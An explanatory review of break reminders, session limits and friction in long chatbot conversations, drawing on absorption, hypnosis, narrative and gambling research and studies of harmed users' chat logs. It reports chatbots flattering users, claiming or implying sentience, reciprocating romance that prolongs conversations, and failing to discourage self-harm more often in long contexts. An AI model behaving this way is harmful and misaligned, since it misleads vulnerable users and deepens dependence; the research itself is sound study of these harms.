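# Breaks, friction and session limits in long, absorbing conversations with AI

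## What are these interruptions, and how are they supposed to work?

Interruptions are features that pause, slow, redirect or end a conversation with a chatbot. The simplest is a notice that suggests a break. Others delay the next reply, ask the user a question, or lock the conversation for a set time. Companies now build these features into their chatbots, and some laws require them, largely out of concern for people who spend hours at a stretch talking about their feelings, relationships or beliefs. One hope is that people who step away from an absorbing conversation will think more clearly about its subject.

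In a hypothetical case, a person opens a chatbot at ten in the evening and asks whether to leave their partner. Three hours later they are still typing. They have gone over old quarrels, the shared lease and something a friend said in the spring, and the chatbot has answered every message within seconds. The chat now includes a draft message to the partner, ready to copy. Then a notice appears suggesting a break, which the person can close with one click.

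### Absorption, deliberation, companion chatbots and sessions

Absorption is a state in which an experience takes up so much attention that time, surroundings and other goals fade. *The Role of Trait and State Absorption in the Enjoyment of Music* quotes a long-standing definition by the psychologists Auke Tellegen and Gilbert Atkinson, who describe absorption as a disposition for having episodes of "total" attention. This disposition is a trait that some people have more of than others, while someone absorbed in a late-night conversation is in the momentary state. The two don't always occur together. The paper suggests that a laboratory may bring on the state mainly in people high in the trait, while familiar and comfortable surroundings may bring it on in many more. A bedroom at night is closer to the second setting than most experiments are.

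People absorbed in an activity tend to lose track of time. According to *The time of your life*, a paper on how people judge the speed of time, attention given to an activity is not available for monitoring the clock, and the hours later seem to have passed quickly. This is the best argument for a reminder set by an external clock. But the same narrow focus may make people miss the reminder. *Hyperfocus*, a review of research on intense concentration, describes how people can miss information irrelevant to a task when the task takes up most of their attention, though it calls its account of the mechanism mostly speculative.

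Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against a belief or choice in the light of one's own goals. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the practical kind as "resolving, through reflection, the question of what one is to do". It also discusses reflection about what to believe, which weighs the considerations for and against a conclusion. The person in the example needs both kinds, first to work out whether their partner really behaves as they have come to think over three hours of typing, and then to decide what to do about it. Good deliberation could lead them to leave or to stay, so it can't be judged by how cautious their choice is.

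The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that can meet social or emotional needs and keep up a relationship across many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical assistance, along with some video game characters and voice-activated speakers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* finds this definition slightly broader than the one in New York's earlier law, because only New York's refers to a chatbot's ability to remember the user's history or start a conversation unprompted. A general assistant that also helps with spreadsheets could plausibly meet the California definition, since the exclusions cover bots with only those uses.

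A session is a stretch of use without a long gap, and it may cover several chats. Whoever does the counting decides how long the gap must be, and that choice can determine whether a reminder appears. Suppose a person stops halfway through a three-hour evening to make tea and stays away for twenty minutes. With a thirty-minute cut-off, the evening is one session of three hours. With a fifteen-minute cut-off, it is two sessions of eighty minutes each, and a reminder set for ninety minutes never appears. California law requires a break notice at least every three hours in "continuing" interactions with users whom an operator knows to be minors, but it does not define "continuing". Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, a help page for its chatbot Claude, describes a reminder that counts total time in a day, so the tea break makes no difference. Counting minutes also requires a system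 for measuring them. Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard* reports that, according to a wellbeing policy lead at Anthropic, the company had no internal system for measuring time spent on Claude when it began work on its usage dashboard.

### Four features that set interruptions apart

Designers use the term "design friction" for effort, delay or extra steps added on purpose. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) collects 73 such designs from 24 recent papers and sorts most of them by whether they ask more of the user, restrict access to something, or change the system's output. That scheme suits single turns, but in a conversation that has run for hours, it also matters what triggers the interruption, how hard it is to get past, who delivers it, and whether it acts on the person or the model.

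The trigger may be a clock, the user's behaviour or the content of the conversation. Clock triggers cost little to run and don't require reading private messages. Engadget reports that Claude's users can ask for a nudge every 15, 30 or 45 minutes or every few hours, and can set quiet hours for parts of the day. But clock triggers can't distinguish three hours spent on a tax return from three hours spent talking about a marriage. A behaviour trigger might respond to a burst of messages after midnight, or to someone who closes the app and reopens it a minute later. Content triggers depend on software that checks the conversation for signs such as distress, and it can misjudge them. In the example, a clock set to three hours goes off after the draft is written, whereas a content trigger could have gone off at five past ten.

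Interruptions range in strength from a notice, through a required click and a delay, to a lock-out. The security researcher Lorrie Faith Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, placed computer warnings on a similar scale, from a passive icon that changes colour to an active warning that blocks the task until the user responds. Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns* reports that ChatGPT's break reminder is a pop-up that users have to click or tap through, which makes it one step stronger than a bare notice. Anthropic writes of its own reminders and quiet hours that "neither is a hard lock". Cranor warned that frequent, active warnings about minor hazards may teach people to ignore them, along with similar warnings about serious hazards. A person who has dismissed other pop-ups during the day may therefore be more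 likely to ignore a break reminder at one in the morning.

The interface can deliver the interruption, or the chatbot can do it in its own words. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Claude was telling users to go to sleep, sometimes repeatedly and, by one user's account, at 8:30 in the morning. Some users found this thoughtful and others found it annoying. A chatbot can also interrupt by declining to give a verdict. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT should respond to "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", almost exactly the question in the example, with questions and help weighing pros and cons instead of an answer. A pop-up is easy to ignore because it comes from outside the conversation. A suggestion from the chatbot may carry more weight because the person is already talking with it, but it may also prolong the exchange by giving them another message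 to reply to.

Most interruptions act on the person, but some act on the model, or could. A chatbot produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far, called its context, which late at night might hold three hours of one person's account of a relationship. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm and had other models write the next reply. When the researchers included 350 earlier messages before the same exchanges, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm in users who voiced suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The study measured only the replies, not their effect on anyone, but it suggests a weakness in ordinary breaks. Even if someone is calmer after a walk around the block, the model resumes from the same text when they return to the chat.

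A new chat removes most of that text, unless a memory feature carries some of it over or the user retells the story in the same way. OpenAI instead passes sensitive conversations from some models to others it considers safer, and the user may not notice any interruption.

The usual kinds of interruption combine these features as follows.

| Kind | What happens | Usual trigger | Strength | Delivered by | Acts on |
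|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | A notice suggests a pause, and the user can dismiss it | Clock | Notice or required click | Interface, sometimes chatbot | Person |
| Forced break | Use stops for a fixed time that the user cannot skip | Clock or behaviour | Lock-out | Interface | Person |
| Session limit | Use stops after a maximum time per session or day | Clock | Lock-out | Interface | Person |
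| Pacing change | Replies become slower or shorter, or change rhythm | Any | Delay | Chatbot or interface | Person |
| Reflective prompt | A question or task asks users to consider what they are doing, believe or are about to decide | Clock or content | Notice or required step | Either | Person |
| Circuit breaker | A rule halts or redirects the conversation at a set threshold | Content or behaviour | Up to lock-out | Either | Person, model or both |

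A "circuit breaker" here means halting or redirecting a conversation. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for a model-training technique. Not every halt is for the user's benefit. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes models that can end persistently abusive conversations, a feature the company developed mainly in case the models have interests worth protecting.

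### Five links between a notice and a better decision

For a break reminder to improve the decision in the example, the person has to notice it, pause, reconsider, and choose differently, and the new choice has to be better than the old one. Research on safety warnings has long used similar chains. *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) traces a warning from attention through comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behaviour, and points out that any stage can be a bottleneck. That chain ends when the worker complies, for example by putting on goggles where a sign requires them. Someone who complies with a break reminder has only paused, and still has to reconsider and make a different, better choice.

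Some invented numbers show how quickly such a chain thins out. Suppose that 80% of people notice the reminder, 30% of those pause, 40% of those reconsider, and 25% of those choose differently. The share of decisions that change is

0.80 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

Out of 1,000 people, 800 notice the reminder, 240 pause, 96 reconsider and 24 change their minds. A company that looked only at its usage logs would see the 240 pauses and might report that the reminder worked for almost a quarter of users.

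The fifth link can reduce the benefit further, because some of the new choices may be worse. If 15 of the 24 are better and 9 are worse, the net gain is six decisions in a thousand. For example, someone who had good reason to leave, and had finally decided to, may lose their nerve during the break. On the other hand, the 2.4% leaves out a benefit. Of the 96 people who reconsidered, 72 kept their original choice, and some of them now hold it for reasons they have examined. If the aim is to restore deliberation, they count as successes even though their choice didn't change.

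A stronger interruption, such as a lock-out, may change barely more decisions than a reminder. Everyone notices a lock-out and stops, so those two rates rise to 100%. If the later rates stayed the same, 100 people in 1,000 would choose differently, but there is little reason to expect that. The 240 who paused voluntarily were probably already partly inclined to stop and think, while many of the other 760 would spend a forced break waiting for it to end. If only 10% of the full thousand reconsider, and a quarter of those choose differently, the lock-out changes 25 decisions, one more than the reminder did.

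People do not always go through these links in order. Cranor noted that people also skip or repeat some of the steps in the security framework. Someone may dismiss the notice and keep typing, but ten minutes later still have its mention of the time in mind. A good reflective prompt may lead someone to reconsider with hardly any pause. When an interruption acts on the model, the person need not notice or pause at all, but the replies have to improve and the better replies have to affect what the person thinks.

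### Shorter use and better judgment

Chen and Gero note that much of the friction in social media and digital wellbeing tools is meant to discourage or end use, whereas theirs was meant to keep people involved in a task while they used a chatbot. They dropped designs that held back a reply for a long time, partly because a long lock-out during a quick exchange could feel like a punishment. They then tested six frictions on 24 people doing short writing tasks. All six made the tasks take longer and increased people's sense that the writing was their own. Feeling that a text is one's own is not the same as judging well, but the result does show that friction can deepen involvement and lengthen use at the same time.

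In the example, an interruption can achieve one aim without the other. The person might see the notice, decide that it is late, send the draft as it stands and go to bed, which reduces use without improving judgment. Or the chatbot might ask what they would want if the last quarrel had never happened, and they might spend another forty minutes answering and then delete the draft. OpenAI has written that, often, "less time in the product is a sign it worked". That fits someone who came with a question and left with an answer. It fits less well when the question is whether to end a relationship, since a person who leaves quickly may have settled the matter or may only have grown tired of it.

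Shorter use can still be worth having for its own sake. A person who stops at one o'clock instead of three gets two more hours of sleep, whatever they decide about the partner, and a parent or regulator may reasonably want only that. A session limit can achieve this even if the later links in the chain don't follow. Evidence about those links is needed only for the further claim that the person will also decide better.

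## Does absorption weaken judgment?

A break can restore judgment only if something about the session had weakened it, and absorption is the most obvious possible cause. Psychologists have studied absorption as a personality trait, in hypnosis, in people reading stories, and in people playing slot machines or scrolling through social media. The best evidence that absorption weakens judgment comes from readers, who find less to criticise in a story when it absorbs them more. The hypnosis experiments give less reason for concern, because people accept suggestions almost as readily when they are wide awake and on their guard. The main studies of slot machines and social media include no findings on how well people judge.

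### Absorption as a trait

Tellegen and Atkinson described absorption as a trait in 1974 in *Openness to Absorbing and Self-Altering Experiences ("Absorption"), a Trait Related to Hypnotic Susceptibility*. Tellegen's questionnaire has 34 statements that people mark as true or false of themselves, including one about sometimes "stepping outside" oneself into a different state of being and another about complete immersion in nature or art. The score measures the lasting trait, not the momentary state, and does not directly measure how well a person reasons.

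In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) gave the absorption questionnaire to 69 students who had just read a story about a murder. They compared high scorers (averaging about 24 out of 34) with low scorers (about 13). The two groups did not differ reliably in how closely their beliefs matched the story or in how they rated its characters. A study this small could have missed a small effect, but the result does not support the idea that people prone to absorption are easily swayed in general.

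The students' absorption in that particular story did matter, as described below, but the trait predicted it poorly. In an earlier sample, the two correlated at 0.24, so the trait accounted for about 6% of the differences in how absorbed people became. A chatbot company that screened its users with a personality questionnaire would therefore miss many of the people who become deeply absorbed in a conversation.

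### Hypnosis with and without a trance

A hypnosis session usually opens with an induction. The hypnotist may ask the person to relax, imagine a scene or stare at a fixed point, though some hypnotists use confusion or a sudden movement instead. The hypnotist then makes suggestions. *How is hypnosis measured*, Hypnosis and Suggestion's web guide to the standard scales, gives the example of a suggestion that the person's arm is growing lighter. The person passes if the arm rises and seems to float effortlessly. At the end, the hypnotist typically cancels the suggestions and counts the person back to full alertness.

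A break reminder, like a hypnotist's final count, attempts only to wake someone up. Undoing what the person was told is a separate step. Suggestions can take effect after a session is over, as posthypnotic suggestions are meant to, so hypnotists cancel the ones that aren't meant to last.

In *Imaginative Suggestibility and Hypnotizability* (2001), Irving Kirsch and Braffman conclude that people respond to suggestion almost as much without hypnosis as after a hypnotic induction, and that the same people tend to respond strongly in both conditions. Several experiments going back to 1933, including one the two published in 1999, support this.

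Defenders of hypnosis answered that highly suggestible people may slip into a trance on hearing a suggestion, even without an induction, so the "waking" group isn't really awake. A worried relative might think much the same about someone three hours into a chat. Kirsch, Mazzoni and colleagues (2008) tested the idea in two ways in *Slipping into Trance*. They first asked ten highly suggestible students, selected from about 400, to see colour in a grey pattern and grey in a coloured one, with and without an induction. The students rated their state from 1 (normal) to 4 (deeply hypnotised). Without an induction, the average was 1.40 and nobody reported being hypnotised. With one, the average was 3.10. The students described similar changes in colour either way, although ten people are too few to rule out a difference.

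The larger experiment is more useful here because it included something like a warning. Kirsch and colleagues randomly assigned 136 students to either an ordinary hypnotic induction or instructions to "remain fully alert and wide awake" and to come out of anything that felt hypnotic as quickly as possible. Both groups then heard the same seven suggestions. The hypnosis group passed an average of 1.73 and the alert group 1.20. This difference was statistically significant, but the groups did not differ reliably in how strongly they felt the suggested effects. They differed much more in whether they felt they had been in a trance (1.15 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 4).

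So the warning reduced the students' feeling of being in a trance more than it reduced their response to suggestion. If breaks in a chat work the same way, a person could feel clear-headed after one and still be nearly as open to whatever the chatbot had suggested. However, the students were responding to harmless suggestions in a laboratory, where nothing as serious as a marriage was at stake.

Researchers still disagree about what an induction does. Some think it produces a special state of consciousness. Others think people respond for ordinary reasons, because they expect to, want to, and play the part of a hypnotised person as they understand it. The 2008 experiment fits the second view fairly well, since both groups expected to respond to about three suggestions and their results were close. A commentary on the website Cosmic Pancakes argues for the induction from older data. It reports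 an effect of 0.80 standard deviations in one early study. For a 1966 study, it reports 0.64 when people are compared with themselves and 0.42 when they are compared with another group. In the 2008 experiment, the hypnosis and alert groups differed by 0.38 standard deviations in the number of suggestions passed. The two sides therefore get similar numbers when they compare separate groups, and disagree mainly about what those numbers mean.

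None of this measures judgment. The closest idea in hypnosis research is the "frontal inhibition" account, which proposes that hypnosis impairs the frontal lobes, so that people stop planning and checking ideas against reality. Wagstaff, Cole and Brunas-Wagstaff, in *Effects of hypnotic induction and hypnotic depth on phonemic fluency*, describe earlier studies that support it. In those studies, people did worse after an induction on tests of phonemic fluency, such as listing words that begin with a given letter. But only highly hypnotisable people showed the drop, and the samples were small and narrowly selected. Even a solid result of this kind would fall far short of showing that an absorbed person weighs reasons badly.

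### Readers lost in a story

Research on stories comes closer to studying deliberation because it looks at whether people argue back. Green and Brock call absorption into a story "transportation" and describe it as a blend of attention, imagery and feeling. They contrast it with thinking in which people test a message against their own knowledge and opinions. They theorize that a transported reader temporarily loses touch with some real-world facts and becomes less able, or less willing, to dispute what the story implies.

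Their scale has 15 items, each rated from 1 to 7, so scores run from 15 to 105. Readers report, for example, whether they were mentally involved, whether they kept noticing activity in the room, and how vividly they pictured the characters. Most of the experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a story adapted from a true account, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre.

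In the experiment that bears most on judgment, the 69 students mentioned above went back over the story and circled any "false notes", parts that contradicted a fact or made no sense. Highly transported students circled 4.13 on average, compared with 10.52 for the others. Students who enjoy thinking for its own sake did no better than anyone else at finding them. The result matters for breaks because the students did the circling after finishing the story and filling in a series of questionnaires, and those it had absorbed most were still the least critical of it.

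Nobody had randomly assigned students to be absorbed, so the link may run the other way, with students becoming more absorbed because they found the story more convincing. The link also looks weaker in a later sample of 146 readers, where the correlation between transportation and false notes was only −0.16. Green and Brock had tried to control absorption by telling some students to read like actors preparing a role and others to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader, but the instructions made little difference. Some of the students told to look for difficult words said they had tried but couldn't because the story had drawn them in.

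The results were clearer with a gentler story, about a boy and his dog who are stranded on the ice and tempted to eat each other. About 165 students read it, and again some of them had to look for difficult words. The task lowered transportation from 63.81 to 58.97. It also weakened the story's effect on beliefs about loyalty and friendship, measured on a seven-point scale. Students who had not read the story averaged 4.50, ordinary readers 4.86 and those looking for difficult words 4.65, so the task removed more than half of a small shift. Students doing the task also remembered the story slightly less well, and in one analysis that allowed for this, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically reliable.

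This is the best causal evidence that lower absorption means less persuasion. It came from giving readers another task to do with the text, which is closer to a reflective prompt than to a break. The task worked on a moderately absorbing story but mostly failed on a gripping one, which may be a problem for designers because interruptions are meant for gripping conversations.

Green and Brock labelled the same text as fact for some readers and as fiction for others. The label made almost no difference to how absorbed readers became or what they believed, even in the experiment where nearly everyone remembered it correctly. A notice that only identifies what people are looking at may not change how they respond to it.

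Later work has kept the main idea. Green and Appel's (2024) review of the field includes reduced resistance to persuasion among the processes that may follow from transportation. The psychologist Andy Luttrell, in notes to a podcast interview with Green, lists three meta-analyses of narrative persuasion published between 2015 and 2020, and a 2011 study in which stories kept persuading people after being proven false. But people can be persuaded without judging badly, as when someone thinks more highly of loyalty after reading about a boy and his dog. The false-notes task is better evidence of weakened judgment because it shows people checking less, whatever they end up believing.

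### Slot machines and social media feeds

Gambling researchers worry about a kind of absorption that players call "the zone". Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017) call it "dark flow" in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*. The name comes from flow, psychologists' term for a pleasant state of total involvement. They measured dark flow by asking players to rate five statements, including "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me", from "not at all" to "extremely".

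Dixon and colleagues recruited regular gamblers in the lobby of a casino in Ontario and analysed data from 136 of them. Each played 250 spins on a machine with one winning line and 250 on a machine with twenty, at 20 cents a spin. The twenty-line game often paid back less than the bet, such as 15 cents, while playing the sounds and animations of a win. A sensor under the button showed that players pressed it about as hard after these disguised losses as after small real wins, and harder than after ordinary losses. The researchers conclude that players were treating the disguised losses as wins.

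That is an error of judgment, but absorption may not have caused it. The machine was playing victory music, which could mislead an alert person too, and the researchers did not report whether players who experienced more dark flow made the error more often. They did report that dark flow rose with the severity of a person's gambling problems (a correlation of 0.57 in the twenty-line game). They also gave everyone a short reasoning test, the Cognitive Reflection Test, but for another purpose, and they left the results out of the paper. So one of the best-known studies of dark flow does not show whether absorbed gamblers reason worse.

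Two other gambling studies are more relevant to this question. *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal, and Dissociative Experience* tested whether people could hold back a response when they saw a "no-go" signal during simulated gambling. People who felt more dissociated did worse at slow and moderate speeds of play, while at fast speeds arousal seemed to be the problem instead. This gives some reason to doubt that slower replies would help chatbot users think more clearly, since dissociation was linked to worse performance in the slower games. However, holding back a button press is much simpler than reconsidering a decision.

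The other result is closer to what deliberation means here because it concerns people's own goals. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2016) describes an experiment with 59 students in a virtual casino. Dissociation helped to explain why students with more gambling symptoms exceeded the spending limits they had set themselves, but only among those who weren't reminded of the limit. This fits the idea that absorbed people lose sight of a goal and can return to it when reminded. The experiment doesn't show that pausing is enough, and in another experiment in the same review, breaks did not reduce dissociation.

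*I Don't Even Remember What I Read* (2022), by Baughan, Zhang and colleagues, examines a different kind of absorption, on social media. It uses "normative dissociation" to mean everyday experiences in which attention narrows and self-awareness fades, such as daydreaming or losing oneself in a film. For four weeks, 43 people used a version of Twitter that the researchers had built. After three minutes of use, and every fifteen minutes after that, the app prompted them to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they were using it "without really paying attention to what I am doing". Eighteen people agreed at least once, 58 times in all, but average scores were below 2.

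Baughan and colleagues argue that people in this state cannot simply use self-control to stop, because they have lost self-awareness and a sense of choice. But that loss comes from the definition of dissociation. The study did not test for it, and did not measure decisions or reasoning. Its single question is also inherently difficult to answer, because people have to notice that they aren't paying attention, and stopping to answer makes them pay attention again.

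The person deciding whether to leave their partner is probably not in this state. One participant scrolled on autopilot and could not remember what they had read, whereas someone who has spent three hours writing about a relationship is likely to remember much of it and may be thinking hard. If they have a problem, it is more likely that they are thinking about one version of events and little else.

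### From hypnotists and novels to chatbots

A long conversation with a chatbot resembles a hypnotic induction in some ways. The user's attention narrows to a screen, they may come to like and trust the chatbot, and the same ideas recur. Baughan and colleagues also cite a study by Olson and others in which people with more signs of smartphone addiction tended to be more hypnotisable. But that correlation doesn't show that phones hypnotise anyone. None of the studies in this section measured absorption or suggestibility in people using a chatbot, so applying their results to chatbots is reasoning by analogy.

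Analogies with hypnosis face an old objection, which Kirsch and colleagues quote from the psychologist John Chaves. If people can drift into hypnosis without an induction, every psychologist who studies learning or reaction times would have to keep checking that no participant had done so, and would need a way to tell without simply assuming it. Researchers have found no agreed physical or behavioural sign of a trance, so they rely on what people report, and the same applies to chatbot users. Believing what a chatbot says is no evidence of a trance, because people accept suggestions without being in one.

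The kinds of absorption in this section may not be closely related. The absorption trait correlates only weakly with transportation into a story, and scores on dissociation questionnaires correlate weakly at best with hypnotisability. A finding about gamblers who lose track of time may not apply to readers who stop criticising a story, let alone to people who write to a chatbot.

The biggest difference is that a chatbot user takes part. A hypnotised person mostly listens and a reader can't change the plot, but a chatbot user asks questions, objects, changes the subject and corrects the chatbot. This could protect judgment. Writing out a problem forces people to put their reasons into words, and a user who types "that's not fair to him, though" is arguing back, which transported readers seem to do less.

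Taking part could also make things worse. In the example, the person supplies most of the story, so they would have to doubt their own account to find a false note in it. Green and Brock found that transported readers liked the sympathetic characters more. In a conversation about a bad relationship, the sympathetic character is the user, and the partner isn't there to object. If the finding carried over, an absorbed user would become increasingly convinced they were right. This is a guess, and Green and Brock limited their predictions to stories meant for the public, not the ones people tell about themselves.

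The research on stories therefore seems the most relevant of the four lines, and it isn't especially encouraging about breaks. It suggests that people check less when they are absorbed, that this effect can last after the experience ends, and that giving people a critical task may help if the material isn't too gripping.

### Other reasons for poor judgment late in a session

If the person does judge badly at one in the morning, absorption is only one possible reason, and the others would call for different remedies.

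They may simply be tired. Three hours of writing about painful things is hard work, and someone who began at ten in the evening has probably been awake since early morning. Long sessions usually run late, but length and lateness are separate causes of tiredness, since someone can also write for three hours on a Sunday morning or chat for five minutes at 3 a.m.

People absorbed in a long conversation with AI may also have been in distress before they opened the app. Dixon and colleagues found that gamblers with more symptoms of depression reported more dark flow (a correlation of 0.51), and they suspect that some gamblers play to escape their thoughts. On that account, low mood leads to both the absorption and the bad decisions. Someone who spends the night talking to a chatbot because they are miserable might make bad decisions however the conversation went.

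The evidence for this is inconsistent. Kruger, Dixon and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, ran a similar experiment with 110 gamblers and found no link between depression and dark flow in the twenty-line game (a correlation of −0.02). They had stopped the game every 50 spins to ask players what they were thinking about, and they believe this broke the players' flow. If they are right, a brief question is enough to disturb absorption, which would suggest that reflective prompts could work. But the experiment had no uninterrupted group for comparison. It also had a smaller share of problem gamblers than the earlier study (13 of 110, compared with 39 of 136), which alone might have weakened the link.

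Finally, the chatbot may be at fault. A model that flatters its users by agreeing with them and praising their insight gives them worse material to reason with, and three hours of agreement could mislead even an alert person. In the replayed conversations described earlier, the models gave worse replies when Moore and colleagues included more of the history. The users' absorption can't explain this difference, because the messages were the same.

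These explanations lead to different predictions about when judgment should be at its worst and what should improve it.

| Suspected cause | When judgment should be worst | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Whenever the conversation has taken over attention, at any hour | Something that redirects attention, even briefly |
| Fatigue from effort | After long, demanding sessions, at any hour | A proper rest |
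| Late hour | At night, even in short sessions | Leaving the decision until morning |
| Earlier distress | From the first message | Help with the distress, from a person or a service |
| Flattery by the model | After a long run of agreement, even in a rested user | Different replies, a new chat or a second opinion |

The causes can also act together, so when a break helps, it is hard to tell why. If the person closes the app at one in the morning, sleeps, and deletes the draft at breakfast, they are no longer absorbed, but they are also rested, it is daytime, and the chatbot has stopped agreeing with them. A five-minute pause would have changed only some of these conditions.

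## What happens as conversations with AI grow long?

The most detailed record of very long conversations with chatbots comes from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed these people's chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* and found that conversations tended to be longer when they involved romance or the chatbot claimed to be conscious. This doesn't show that length itself causes harm. Research on ordinary users suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot may be more informative than how long they stay. A chatbot's replies can also get worse as a conversation grows long, and some companion apps make it harder to leave.

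### Chat logs from 19 people

Moore and colleagues found their participants through a survey and through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. They included only logs that showed signs of delusional thinking. Nine people developed pseudoscientific theories, including one who believed they had invented a way to travel faster than light. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

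Most conversations were short, even in this group. The logs hold 391,562 messages from users and chatbots in 4,761 conversations, with a median of 14 messages per conversation. A few very long conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages, raise the mean to about 82. Each conversation is a single chat thread, which someone can return to over days or weeks. The researchers measured length in messages rather than minutes and did not define when a session ended, so the study can't show how long anyone spent chatting in one sitting.

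The number and length of conversations also varied widely among participants. One had 527 conversations, at least half of them no longer than six messages, while another had only 83, with a median of 196 messages. Conversations did not steadily lengthen as people became more involved. Of the 14 participants with more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their recorded history.

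The researchers drew up 28 codes to describe what people and chatbots wrote, such as "the user expresses romantic interest" and "the chatbot claims to have feelings". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message along with the three before it and scored it from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted a code. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but those about self-harm and violence required at least 9.

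They then checked the model against people, using 20 messages for each code, half of which the model had flagged. Three researchers judged each message without seeing the model's answer. The model's labels matched the majority's judgment on 77.9% of the 560 messages, and most of its errors were false positives. The majority confirmed 183 (61%) of the 299 messages the model flagged, and the model missed only 8. Some of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high. By the model's count, for example, chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, but people confirmed only 4 of the 13 messages flagged for this in the check.

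The model agreed with people more often on the codes that matter most for length, which were chatbots expressing romantic interest and chatbots claiming or implying that they were sentient. It matched people's judgments on 19 of 20 messages for each. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

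### Romance and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of message come before a long stretch of further conversation. For every message they worked out how many messages were left in the conversation and what fraction of it was already over. Then, for each code separately, they fitted this equation:

log(messages left) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

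Because the equation uses logarithms, raising e to the power of β₁ gives a ratio. If β₁ is 0.69, the ratio is about 2, so messages with the code have about twice as many messages after them as other messages at the same relative point. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot, and above 1.5 for chatbots misrepresenting their sentience.

The equation compares messages at the same relative point in their conversations, so it comes close to comparing the conversations' total lengths. Halfway through a conversation of 100 messages, 50 are left, and halfway through one of 200, 100 are left. A ratio of 2 therefore means roughly that romantic messages appear in conversations twice as long. Romance may have lengthened those conversations, but it's also possible that long conversations gave romance more time to develop, or that people who wanted a romance arrived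 already intending to talk for a long time.

The equation also has no term for the individual person. Suppose one participant role-plays romances and has long conversations about everything, while another asks brief questions about physics. Pooling their messages would link romance with length even if romance never prolonged a single conversation. This is a real risk here because one participant sent or received 31% of all the messages in the logs, and two participants account for 48%. The researchers adjusted their margins of error because messages from the same person tend to be alike, but this doesn't remove the differences between people. They present the results as correlations and call for research that could establish causes.

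The study also can't show whether long conversations are more dangerous than short ones, because everyone in it reported harm or had a relative who did. Someone who spends a year writing a novel with a chatbot might produce logs just as long and come to no harm, but the study includes no such people for comparison.

### How long, how often and how habitual

Earlier research had treated time spent as the main warning sign. In 2025, Fang and colleagues published a joint MIT and OpenAI trial that asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People who spent more time using ChatGPT reported more loneliness, less time with others, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. The effects were small, with coefficients of about 0.03 to 0.06 (summarised in Guingrich and Graziano, 2025, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*).

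Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the topic of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how long to talk beyond five minutes. Lonely people may simply have talked for longer. The trial also had no group that didn't use the chatbot, so changes over the four weeks might have happened anyway.

Later studies added comparison groups. Chandra and colleagues, also in 2025, followed 149 people for five weeks and encouraged 89 of them to spend at least ten minutes a day using a chatbot for social and emotional purposes. Those 89 became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

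Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, social health or the effects they saw on their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

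Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued after it ended. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, 14 chatbot users (22%) had continued, compared with 40 word-game players (62%). Six chatbot users and 26 players were still active at four weeks.

This counts against the idea that companion chatbots hook whoever tries them. It is weaker evidence about the people in Moore and colleagues' logs, who had sought out a chatbot themselves and stayed for months. Participants in the trial were paid volunteers who chatted for ten minutes a day, far less than someone who chats for three hours a night. A small minority could also become strongly attached without moving the average for a group of this size. Wordle gives players one new puzzle a day, which usually takes a few minutes. It still produced the stronger habit, so a strong habit doesn't require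 long sessions.

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who agreed that they felt dependent on AI chatbots differed from the other 216 in how often they used chatbots and how much their use had changed, but not in how long ago they had started or how long they used chatbots in one sitting. The typical dependent user used a chatbot several times a day and said their use had increased a lot, while the typical user in the other group did so several times a week and reported a small increase. Milton and colleagues contrast these results with laws on companion chatbots, which treat long sessions as the sign of trouble.

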